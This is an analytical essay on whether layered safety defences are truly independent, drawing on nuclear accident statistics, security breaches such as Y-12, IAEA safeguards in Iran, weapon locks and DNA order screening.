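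The tsunami disabled several layers within minutes. War can disable them more slowly, by cutting the power, prolonging the outage, blocking fuel deliveries and endangering repair crews. Because war continues, a layer that survives one attack may face another before the other layers are restored. A calculation that treats the loss of a power line and the loss of fuel deliveries as independent accidents would badly underestimate the danger. The ceasefires help because they pause the fighting, which is the common cause of these failures, but both armies must agree to them.

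### How to show independence

A good start is to list everything each layer needs to work, including electricity, air, water, instruments, access routes and people. Anything that appears under two layers is a possible common cause of failure. At Fukushima, such a list would have shown that the relief valves, vents and water gauges all needed control power, and that the air-cooled generators depended on switchboards in a basement. The list also has to trace supplies from outside the site, because Zaporizhzhia's generators look independent of the grid on paper.

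Engineers can then take one hazard at a time, such as flooding, and increase its assumed severity until layers start to fail. If several layers fail at the same flood height, they are not independent of floods, however different they look. Engineers should test beyond the largest event that designers consider credible, because real events can exceed it. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. The helium escaped much faster than in the "maximum credible incident" of an earlier risk analysis (Sakharov 2026, *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*).

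Design can make independence easier to check. One of the accelerator's detectors, ATLAS, has a safety system that can put equipment into a safe state without using the routine control system. An inspector can test this by switching off the controls and seeing whether the protection still works. Drills can test people in a similar way. The IAEA recommends practising for severe accidents with the equipment that crews would use in one, and a drill that starts with the power, instruments and lights out tests far more than one in which a single pump fails.

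Operating records also help if they include near misses and joint failures. When two layers fail together much more often than the product of their separate failure rates, they share a cause, even if nobody has found it yet. A record without failures is much weaker evidence. Zaporizhzhia's generators have worked in all 28 losses of off-site power, but even if every loss were an equal test, 28 successes would only rule out a failure rate above about 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that two layers fail together less than 1 time in 1,000 would take about 3,000 joint challenges without a double failure.

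No reactor will face 3,000 great tsunamis, so for rare hazards engineers can find dependence between layers but cannot prove that none remains. A cautious analyst would therefore give q a minimum value above zero, based on how often plants have met events worse than they were designed for. The analyst would give a new layer much credit only if someone could name a shared cause of failure that the layer would survive.

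## Whether the accident record matches the calculated risk

Reactor meltdowns are too rare for engineers to measure a single plant's safety from its accident record, so they calculate it. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they use the failure rates of parts and the ways those failures combine to estimate how often accidents should happen. Several researchers have compared these estimates with history and found more accidents than the calculations predicted, but regulators say the comparison is unfair.

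### How the calculation works

In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one of its reactors at one in a million per year. It assumed that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in 100 years and multiplied the three probabilities, taking for granted that the failures would be independent. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites this as one of the earliest such assessments. The NRC published a far more thorough calculation, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975.

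Analysts start with an initiating event, such as the loss of grid power. They then draw an event tree, which splits at each safeguard into one branch where it works and one where it fails. They find the chance of each failure with a fault tree, which traces a failure such as "no generator supplies power" back to causes like bad fuel, a jammed breaker or a maintenance mistake. The table shows a small event tree, with invented numbers, for a reactor that loses grid power once in 20 years on average.

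| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Power back in time? | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work (0.99) | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.0495 |
| Fail (0.01) | Works (0.95) | Yes (0.9) | Safe | 0.0004275 |
| Fail (0.01) | Works (0.95) | No (0.1) | Core damage | 0.0000475 |
| Fail (0.01) | Fails (0.05) | Yes (0.5) | Safe | 0.0000125 |
| Fail (0.01) | Fails (0.05) | No (0.5) | Core damage | 0.0000125 |

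Each frequency is 0.05 multiplied by the probabilities along its row. The two rows that end in core damage add up to 0.00006 a year, or about 1 in 17,000. An event tree can allow for some dependence between layers. In this one, the crew is more likely to restore power in time if the pump works, because the pump gives them hours instead of minutes. But the total doesn't include the risk of a flood that wrecks both the generators and the pump unless the analysts draw a separate tree for it.

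The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978, after a critical review, the NRC announced that it did not regard the study's estimates of overall risk as reliable. The study also found that small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures could matter more than the large pipe break that designers had focused on, according to the NRC report *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). Four years after the study, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak.

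Recent calculations of the chance of core damage at 61 American reactors range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a median near 1 in 20,000. For newer designs, Areva claims about 1 in 1.4 million for its EPR, and Westinghouse claims 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. Siu and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these figures is typically a factor of ten or more, without counting errors in the model itself or sabotage.

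### Counting meltdowns

In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2016), Rose and Sweeting counted four core melts at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011. This is about one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. The Reactor Safety Study's figure lies slightly outside this interval. In *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016), Rose and Sweeting took their results as support for Perrow's theory of normal accidents.

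Their count includes a little-known accident in Scotland in 1967 and treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one. Other people have counted differently, and the choice largely decides the answer. If accidents are independent and happen at a rate r, then T reactor-years should bring rT accidents on average, and the chance of exactly k accidents is

P(k) = e^(−rT) × (rT)^k / k!

If the true rate is 1 accident per 100,000 reactor-years and the world has had 14,400 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents is 0.144. The chance of no accidents is 86.6%, of one 12.5% and of two 0.9%, which leaves about a 1 in 2,200 chance of three or more. The table shows the same calculation for other counts.

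| Accidents counted in 14,400 reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of that many or more if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 1 in 4,800 | 18% | 1 in 2,200 |
| 5: the same, with Fukushima's reactors counted separately | 1 in 2,900 | 1.6% | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 11: those five and six lesser accidents, some at experimental reactors | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2.7 million | Practically nil |

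The shortest list of accidents is easily consistent with a rate of 1 in 10,000, the NRC's goal for calculated core damage. If the true rate were the American median of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least as many accidents as on that list would be only about 4%. The longest list, which Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council presented to the US Senate in 2011, has too many accidents to be plausible under either rate. The result depends as much on how severe an accident must be to count as on which reactor types are included. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) gives a 14% chance of a level 7 accident, the top of the international scale, in a random five-year period, but a 67% chance of an accident at level 4 or above.

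Raju argues for counting Fukushima's three meltdowns separately, because each reactor contributes its own operating years to the total. This is right for estimating how many reactors will melt down, but it doesn't work for the chances in the table, because the formula assumes independent accidents and a single tsunami struck all three reactors.

The timing of these studies also raises their estimates of the accident rate. Researchers took up the question because of Fukushima, so most of their records end just after an accident. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, 443 reactors would have about 1.8 core melts in the 15 years after 2011. There have been none, but the chance of that at their rate is about 1 in 6, so it is only weak evidence against their estimate.

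### Raju's test

Raju asked how likely it is that the true accident rate is as low as the manufacturers claim. He counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years. Before looking at the record, he treated every possible rate as equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives more weight to rates that would make eight accidents likely, and less to the others. For a very low claimed rate r₀, the probability that the true rate is no higher than r₀ after n accidents is approximately

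(r₀T)^(n+1) / (n+1)!

For the EPR, r₀T is about 0.011, and the probability is 5 in a trillion trillion. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises it to 3 in a billion billion, which is still far too low to reconcile the calculated risk with the accident record. Raju then assumed that safety improved steadily as the industry gained experience, by up to a factor of 50. This raised the probability to at most 1 in 100 billion.

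The test shows that past reactors were less safe than makers say the new ones are, but hardly anyone claimed otherwise. None of the eight accidents happened at an EPR or an AP1000. Areva's claimed rate is more than 700 times lower than the rate Raju observed, so limiting improvement to a factor of 50 counts heavily against the claim from the start. Raju's case against the method of calculating risk is stronger than his case against any particular reactor, because designers reached these tiny figures with the same kind of calculation that had missed important accidents before, and no operating record supports them.

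### The regulator's reply

Siu and colleagues object that a worldwide average accident rate ignores differences between reactors. Calculated core damage rates differ by more than a factor of ten among American plants alone, because one site may have more backup generators or a lower flood risk than another. Plants have also changed over time, partly in response to earlier accidents and risk assessments. A rate that includes Chernobyl is therefore weak evidence about the risk at a particular reactor in Ohio today.

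They add that risk assessments are mainly for finding weak points and comparing options, not for forecasting accidents. For instance, analysts can calculate how much a second water supply would reduce core damage. An error that affects both options equally may not change which one ranks higher. Assessments have earned some trust in this role because they drew attention to station blackouts, fires and floods that the older rules had neglected.

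Differences between plants are a good reason not to apply the average accident rate to any one of them, but they don't explain why the total number of accidents would be higher than calculated. Even if half of all reactors are ten times safer than the other half, the expected number of accidents still depends only on the average rate. To test the method fairly, researchers would need to add up the accidents predicted by the calculation each reactor had when it was running, including the reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The argument that reactors have since become safer is also limited, because operators make changes after every accident, so someone could always dismiss the record as out of date.

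Another defence is that many assessments cover only faults that begin inside a plant during normal operation, as specialists cited in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) point out. Nobody should compare such a figure with a record that includes a tsunami, or present it to the public as the plant's total risk.

The calculations are most trustworthy where engineers have plenty of data. The NRC has compared the component failure rates in its assessments with operating experience and found them broadly consistent. Estimates for the rare combinations of failures and the outside events that cause the worst accidents have not been checked this way.

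### Fewer accidents, larger losses

If experience makes reactors safer, the average over sixty years overstates today's danger. Core melts are too few to show a trend, so Rose and Sweeting also looked at lesser accidents. They found no sign that the accident rate fell with experience in a list from the *Guardian*. In a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the rate fell from about 10 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. They considered this improvement small because operating experience had grown about 150-fold.

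Both lists are incomplete. Countries must report significant events to the IAEA, but the agency makes the reports public for only 12 months. Sovacool's list includes 54 accidents in the United States, but the pattern in other countries would suggest about 15. American reactors may have had more accidents, or American journalists and officials may have recorded more of them.

*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) found clearer progress in a larger set of 216 events. It measured each event by its cost, including $6 million for each death. Events costing at least $20 million became much rarer after the 1960s and rarer still after Chernobyl, and have since held steady at around one a year worldwide.

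The costs themselves show a more worrying pattern. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of these events fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the largest losses grew. Wheatley and colleagues describe the later costs with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event costs more than x million dollars is

P(cost > x) = (x / 20)^(−0.55)

By this formula, an event ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare, so the events in each tenfold cost range add nearly three times as much to the total cost as those in the range below. Fukushima cost about $166 billion. About one event in 140 would cost at least that much, so at one event a year there is an even chance of another on that scale within a century. The study's own range for an even chance is 60 to 150 years.

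Chernobyl and Fukushima account for 84% of all the damage in the data, so the estimate of extreme losses depends heavily on two accidents. Part of the fall in the median may also come from better reporting of small events. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (2016) puts the standard error of such forecasts at about 50%. But *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), which used data from before Fukushima (up to 2009), found that accidents costing over $1 billion had been about 100 times as frequent as risk assessments implied.

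If extreme accidents cause most of the losses, a plant can have fewer incidents without becoming much safer overall. In that case, counting core melts understates the importance of the layers that stop a damaged core from contaminating the surrounding land.

### From core damage to release

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly power the cooling pumps. They were running the reactor at low power and had pulled out most of the control rods. The reactor was unstable at low power because its chain reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the rods moved back in, and their graphite ends briefly strengthened the reaction in the lower core. Power surged within seconds, and explosions threw off the reactor's roughly 1,000-tonne lid. The plant had strong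 compartments around some of its pipes but no full containment building over the reactor.

Siu and colleagues compare how much radioactive iodine escaped, and when, in the three best-known accidents. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.

| Accident | Iodine-131 released (terabecquerels) | Time between core damage and release |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 0.55 | About 1 hour |
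| Fukushima, three reactors | 130,000 | 11 to 32 hours |
| Chernobyl | 1,200,000 | Almost none |

Three Mile Island and Chernobyl count equally in a list of core melts, although Chernobyl released about two million times as much iodine. Containment explains only part of the difference. Water trapped much of the iodine at Three Mile Island, and nobody can be sure that an ordinary containment would have survived Chernobyl's explosions. At Chernobyl, a single power surge destroyed the fuel, the reactor and the building within seconds, so the layers of protection could not act one after another.

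A layer of protection that eventually fails can still be valuable if it holds long enough for the next one to work. Fukushima's containments failed slowly, and evacuation began about six hours into the accident, nine hours before the first large release.

The makers of the EPR and AP1000 reactors calculate that about one core-damage accident in nine would lead to a large release. At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, four reactors with full containments suffered severe core damage, and three of them had large releases. One flood caused all three releases, so the record is closer to one failure in two accidents than to three in four, and two accidents are far too few to give a rate.

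### Near misses as evidence

Near misses are much more common than meltdowns, so they offer more data. Since 1979 the NRC has run a programme that calculates how close events at American reactors came to core damage. Analysts take the failures that happened as given and use a risk model to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. In the small event tree above, a plant that lost grid power and then its generators would have had a 12% chance of core damage (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5). For a hidden fault, they calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In general, an event counts as a "precursor" if the result is at least 1 in a million.

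Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, identifies ten precursors in 2024. One was a loss of grid power at the South Texas plant, which had about a 4 in a million chance of leading to core damage. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, made up about 65% of the combined risk, so the number of precursors is a poor measure of the overall risk. However, failures of emergency diesel generators caused 16 precursors in three years, equalling the programme's record high.

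These results are a good check on how often real equipment fails, but a weaker one on the whole calculation, because analysts still use a risk model to estimate the chance that a near miss would have become a meltdown. If they have overlooked a way for the remaining safeguards to fail, they will underestimate that chance.

### The bombs at Goldsboro

The difficulty is greater when people disagree about how effective the remaining safeguard was. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard. Both bombs' switches were set to "safe", but the forces of the crash triggered steps that normally required a person, and both bombs began the arming sequence, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014).

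One bomb came down by parachute and landed intact. Its arming rods had pulled out, its pressure switches had operated as it fell, and its firing mechanism operated when it hit the ground. A single switch that needed a 28-volt signal prevented it from detonating. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, as KVPR (2013) reported. Jones judged that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013).

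Others at Sandia thought the accident could be interpreted more favorably. The nuclear history blog Restricted Data (2013) quotes an account from the laboratory in which some people could say that the bomb "worked exactly like designed", since the last switch held. The other devices had arguably not malfunctioned either, because they responded to a fall from an aircraft, which is what happened. But this means that a breakup in the air could defeat several of them at once, so they were not separate layers in that kind of accident.

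How close the accident came to catastrophe depends on how likely the last switch was to fail. The same account mentions about 30 incidents in which such switches had operated by mistake. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, but the incidents give reason to doubt that the switch was a dependable final barrier.

The other bomb is more troubling because its switch was in the "armed" position after the impact, according to History News Network's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*. Boing Boing (2014), summarising the Sandia report, adds that the bomb could have detonated if the shock had not also damaged the switch's contacts. On that account, the last protection was accidental damage rather than a designed layer.

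### What a clean record can prove

No accident involving a nuclear weapon has caused a nuclear explosion. If such explosions happen independently and at a steady rate, N years without one rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 per N years. The 81 years since 1945 therefore leave open a rate as high as one every 27 years. Weapons have changed since the 1961 Goldsboro accident, so the early years may be a poor guide to today's risk, which could be higher or lower. William Stevens, a former Sandia official, wrote in a 2001 history that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known", according to the National Security Archive (2022).

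Reactor records are also too short to confirm very low accident rates. A former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a nuclear accident there at "1-in-infinity". By the end of 2011, Indian reactors had run for about 357 reactor-years without a core melt, which rules out only rates above about 1 in 120 reactor-years. American plants ran for about 3,840 reactor-years without a large early release, meaning a large escape of radioactive material before people nearby can get to safety. Taken alone, this record rules out rates above 1 in 1,280 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues give a lower upper limit of about 1 in 10,000, but they caution that it depends heavily on what the analyst assumed before looking at the record.

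Even if all of the world's 440 or so reactors were AP1000s, they would have to run for nearly 14,000 years without a core-damage accident to confirm, from experience alone, the design's claimed rate of one such accident per 2 million reactor-years. An early accident could refute the claim much sooner, because if the claim is true, the chance of even one in the first 1,000 reactor-years is only about 1 in 2,000.

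## Whether layers hold against people who try to defeat them

Past accidents are some guide to future ones because floods and faulty valves do not react to defences. But thieves, saboteurs and governments with secret weapons programmes study the defences and change their plans, looking for a path on which every layer is weak. The product rule does not account for this search.

### Choosing the weakest path

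Suppose a site has three layers, and each is weak on one night in ten, independently of the others. An intruder who arrives on a random night has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding all three weak. Someone who knows the state of each layer can wait for such a night, which occurs about once every three years. An employee may know when the layers are weak without having to watch the site.

Attackers can also choose where to strike. Suppose a site has ten routes to its most dangerous material, and r is the chance that every layer along a route fails. A hazard that strikes routes at random gets the average of the ten values, while an informed attacker gets the largest:

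P(random hazard gets through) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀) / 10

P(informed attacker gets through) = max(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₀)

If the defenses on nine routes fail 1 time in 1,000 and those on the tenth fail 1 time in 5, a hazard that takes a route at random gets through about 2% of the time, while an attacker who chooses the weakest route gets through 20% of the time. Making the defenses on the other nine routes ten times stronger would not lower the attacker's chance of success.

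Defenders have some advantages against people that they lack against floods. Fear of prison deters many thieves. And if guards vary their patrols and inspectors choose at random what to check, even a well-informed attacker has to guess, so multiplying the layers' failure rates makes sense again.

### Defined threats and mock attacks

Regulators give a nuclear site a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers it must be able to defeat. The description covers their number, weapons and skills, and whether an employee helps them. Like the design basis for reactor accidents, it has an upper limit that real events can exceed. American rules do not require plant owners to fight off a foreign army, so Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant would have far exceeded an American design basis threat.

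Mock attacks test whether a site meets the standard. The NRC stages one at each American nuclear power plant at least every three years. The exercise tests all the layers together against people looking for a weak path, which separate tests of fences and alarms cannot do. But guards usually know roughly when the mock attack will happen, and nobody can use real violence.

Two-person rules and vetting are meant to stop insiders. If 1 employee in 1,000 would betray the site, two employees chosen at random would both be traitors about 1 time in a million. Real pairs are less independent, because a traitor may recruit a friend, and an honest colleague who trusts the traitor may not watch closely. Vetting can also be a common cause of failure, since the same careless check could let in two traitors. It also assesses people only at the time of the check, and some change later.

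### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores bomb-grade uranium for the US Department of Energy. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through its fences to the uranium storage building. They painted slogans on the building, splashed it with human blood and hammered on its walls.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "multiple system failures on several levels". It criticised "troubling displays of ineptitude" in the response to alarms, a failure to maintain critical equipment and too much reliance on stopgaps. Oak Ridge Today, a local news site, reported that a security camera in the area had not worked for about six months. Guards assumed the people hammering on the building were maintenance workers.

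Stopgaps make layers less independent, which is easy to miss. If a patrol replaces a broken camera, the guards have to detect intruders as well as stop them, so two layers now rely on the same people. Y-12 had $150 million of security equipment and a long-standing reputation for good security, but managers could not tell from either how the layers would perform together.

Tests of the guards were not reliable either. The DOE Office of Inspector General later reported that a federal inspector examining security after the break-in found a copy of the guards' written test in a patrol vehicle the day before some of them were due to take it. Officials had to rewrite the test. The security systems also remained poor. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes a later inspector general's report that they still needed "extensive reengineering" after more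 than $50 million of upgrades.

The layers meant to detect intruders failed against activists with no military training, so a skilled team would probably have had at least as much time before being detected. The break-in does not prove that thieves could have stolen uranium, because the activists were unarmed and never got inside the building, and guards might have reacted faster to gunfire.

### Thefts and insiders

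Since the early 1990s, authorities have seized stolen highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium in about 20 known cases, mostly in small amounts. In 1992 an employee of the Luch institute, near Moscow, took about 1.5 kilograms of HEU over several months without the institute noticing. Police found the uranium by luck when they arrested him with acquaintances who had stolen batteries.

Bunn and Sagan wrote that insiders had committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Insiders already have permission to pass the fences, and they may know which alarms nobody trusts. But authorities mostly learned of these thefts when they recovered the material, so thefts by people who found a discreet buyer would mostly be missing from the record.

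The IAEA keeps a wider list of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Its member countries reported 4,626 of them from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). About 8% probably involved trafficking or malicious use and 68% probably did not. It is unclear whether the rest did. The IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents in 2024, three of them probably linked to trafficking or malicious use.

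Most of these incidents involve material that nobody could make into a bomb, such as radioactive sources for hospitals and industry, but they are useful evidence of where control is weakest. Almost 55% of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts on the list happened during authorised transport. In the past decade the share was nearly 70%, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). A lorry on a public road has fewer layers around it than a building does. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the material has not been recovered in more than 59% of the thefts during transport.

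### Inspecting a government

Guards and two-person rules are no help if the government that controls them wants a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards are inspections and accounting meant to detect a country diverting nuclear material to weapons. They cannot stop the diversion, so they are useful only if other governments respond.

The agency sets targets for how much missing material its inspectors should detect and how soon. The target amount, a "significant quantity", is roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for losses in production. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kilograms of U-235. The timeliness goal for detecting such a loss is one month for separated plutonium or HEU, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for uranium that needs further enrichment.

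Accounting alone often cannot meet these targets. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and random checks. If a government has emptied 10 of 100 containers, inspectors who open 20 at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container, but they may find none if the government picks the 20.

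Random checks work only on containers that inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium at secret sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors did not visit. The layers around the declared material were fairly good, so Iraq built most of its programme outside them. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to take highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make a bomb within months. Inspectors discovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the war and the United Nations gave them much wider powers.

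The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997, was the main response. A country that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes at a few hours' notice, and take dust samples that may reveal secret work. More than 140 countries have a protocol in force. But accepting one is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear work can refuse. Iran applied one from 2016 but stopped in 2021.

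Better detection does not guarantee a response. In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, but it still tested a bomb in 2006.

### Iran in late 2026

Inspectors knew Iran's most worrying stockpile well, unlike Iraq's secret programme. By June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. JNS, a news agency, reported that this could be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that inspectors had put seals on about 440 kilograms at their last visit (UN News, 2026).

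Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear sites were attacked again in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA (2026) told its board that it stopped all inspections in Iran that month and resumed them around early June, but only at the Bushehr power plant.

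*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was still the only Iranian site that inspectors visited in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting. They are supposed to check highly enriched uranium monthly, but by then they had not seen Iran's for 17 months. The IAEA said in September that it could not establish the stockpile's size, composition or location (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). Its chief, Rafael Grossi, believes much of the stockpile is in tunnels at Isfahan.

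Inspectors also don't know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is. Iran declared the plant, which is at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" that Iran still hasn't let them see the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

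The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and point out that inspectors have long been ready to return. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. Each side is partly right, because the attacks interrupted the monitoring and Iran has since prevented inspectors from restoring it.

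Iran's case shows that seals, cameras, accounts and visits all depend on the consent of the country under inspection, so its refusal is a common-cause failure that can disable them all. Attacking the sites to reduce the hazard also destroyed the most reliable knowledge of where the uranium was. None of this shows that Iran has diverted the uranium.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Coded locks are meant to prevent unauthorized use of a country's own nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American weapons in Europe were sometimes on allied aircraft with little more than a single American guard beside them. President Kennedy ordered coded locks for these weapons in 1962. The lock, called a permissive action link, prevents a weapon from arming without the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

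A lock inside a weapon protects it even if guards lose track of it, as they did with six missiles from Minot, North Dakota, in 2007, or if a disloyal guard doesn't have the code. But commanders want weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise, and these aims conflict. Suppose each person in the chain would join an unauthorised launch 1 time in 1,000 and would fail to act on a genuine order 1 time in 20.

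| People who must all agree | Chance that all join an unauthorised launch | Chance that a genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 10% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 14% |

Having more crews eases the conflict between carrying out genuine orders and preventing unauthorised launches. With five crews of two people, any two of which can launch, a genuine order fails only about 1 time in 2,400, and an unauthorised launch still needs four people. American land-based missiles use a similar arrangement. But the calculation assumes that crews fail independently. If an attack destroys the headquarters that holds the codes, no crew can launch.

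Some forces have resisted locks because they feared a lock could delay or prevent an ordered launch. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the code could not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. Crews of British missile submarines can fire without a code from shore, because an attack might leave nobody alive to send one. Britain relies on the crew's discipline and on a requirement that several people act together.

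Nobody is known to have used a nuclear weapon without authority. Locks on the weapons may be part of the reason, but there is no record of how many people would have tried without them. The locks also don't protect against a reckless order from the person entitled to give it.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded in 2010 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at an Army laboratory in Maryland. Ivins had helped investigators analyse the spores. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from.

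If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, his laboratory's locks and guards were irrelevant, because he had permission to work with anthrax. Only vetting and his colleagues could have stopped him. Psychiatrists who later reviewed his records concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Keeping account of the laboratory's anthrax would also have been a weak defence. A nuclear bomb takes kilograms of material, but microbes multiply, so a loss too small to measure can matter.

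The United States tightened vetting after the anthrax attacks, but it also paid for many more laboratories to work on dangerous pathogens. Each new recruit, like each extra guard, might be a dangerous insider. Emergency response limited the harm, as doctors gave antibiotics to thousands of people who might have inhaled spores. Anthrax also rarely spreads from person to person, and a contagious agent would have left much less room for error.

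### Screening DNA orders

Vetting laboratory staff does not cover people who might build a pathogen from ordered DNA. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) proposed that they do this voluntarily. Later guidance from the department's preparedness office, ASPR, also asked customers and the makers of benchtop DNA machines to take precautions. In 2024 a White House framework linked screening to federal research funding, but it relied on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance.

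On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with one that checks the suppliers. The table follows NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*.

| Who or what | Rule once the policy is fully in force, in October 2027 |
|---|---|
| Researchers with federal life-science funding | Must buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers |
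| Certified suppliers | Must screen orders with approved software, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years |
| New benchtop machines from those suppliers | Must refuse jobs that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions offline |
| Machines already in laboratories | Makers may offer trade-ins or buy-backs |
| Privately funded laboratories and individuals | No requirement |
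| Suppliers with only private customers | Screening remains voluntary |

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the software and suppliers with mock orders, much as the NRC tests guards with mock attacks. This is an improvement on self-certification, but the testing depends on funding that NIST may not get.

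Partial coverage gives much less protection against a deliberate opponent than it appears to. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would meet an effective check 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could always avoid the checks. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep that information from people with bad intentions. Secrecy helps, but requiring every supplier to screen would leave fewer gaps to conceal.

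Only Congress can impose such a rule in the United States, and NTI wants it to merge two pending bipartisan bills. Large American suppliers back a universal requirement, partly because they now compete with firms that save money by not screening. Other countries would still need their own rules, which Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on. Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may start screening so they can keep selling to American customers.

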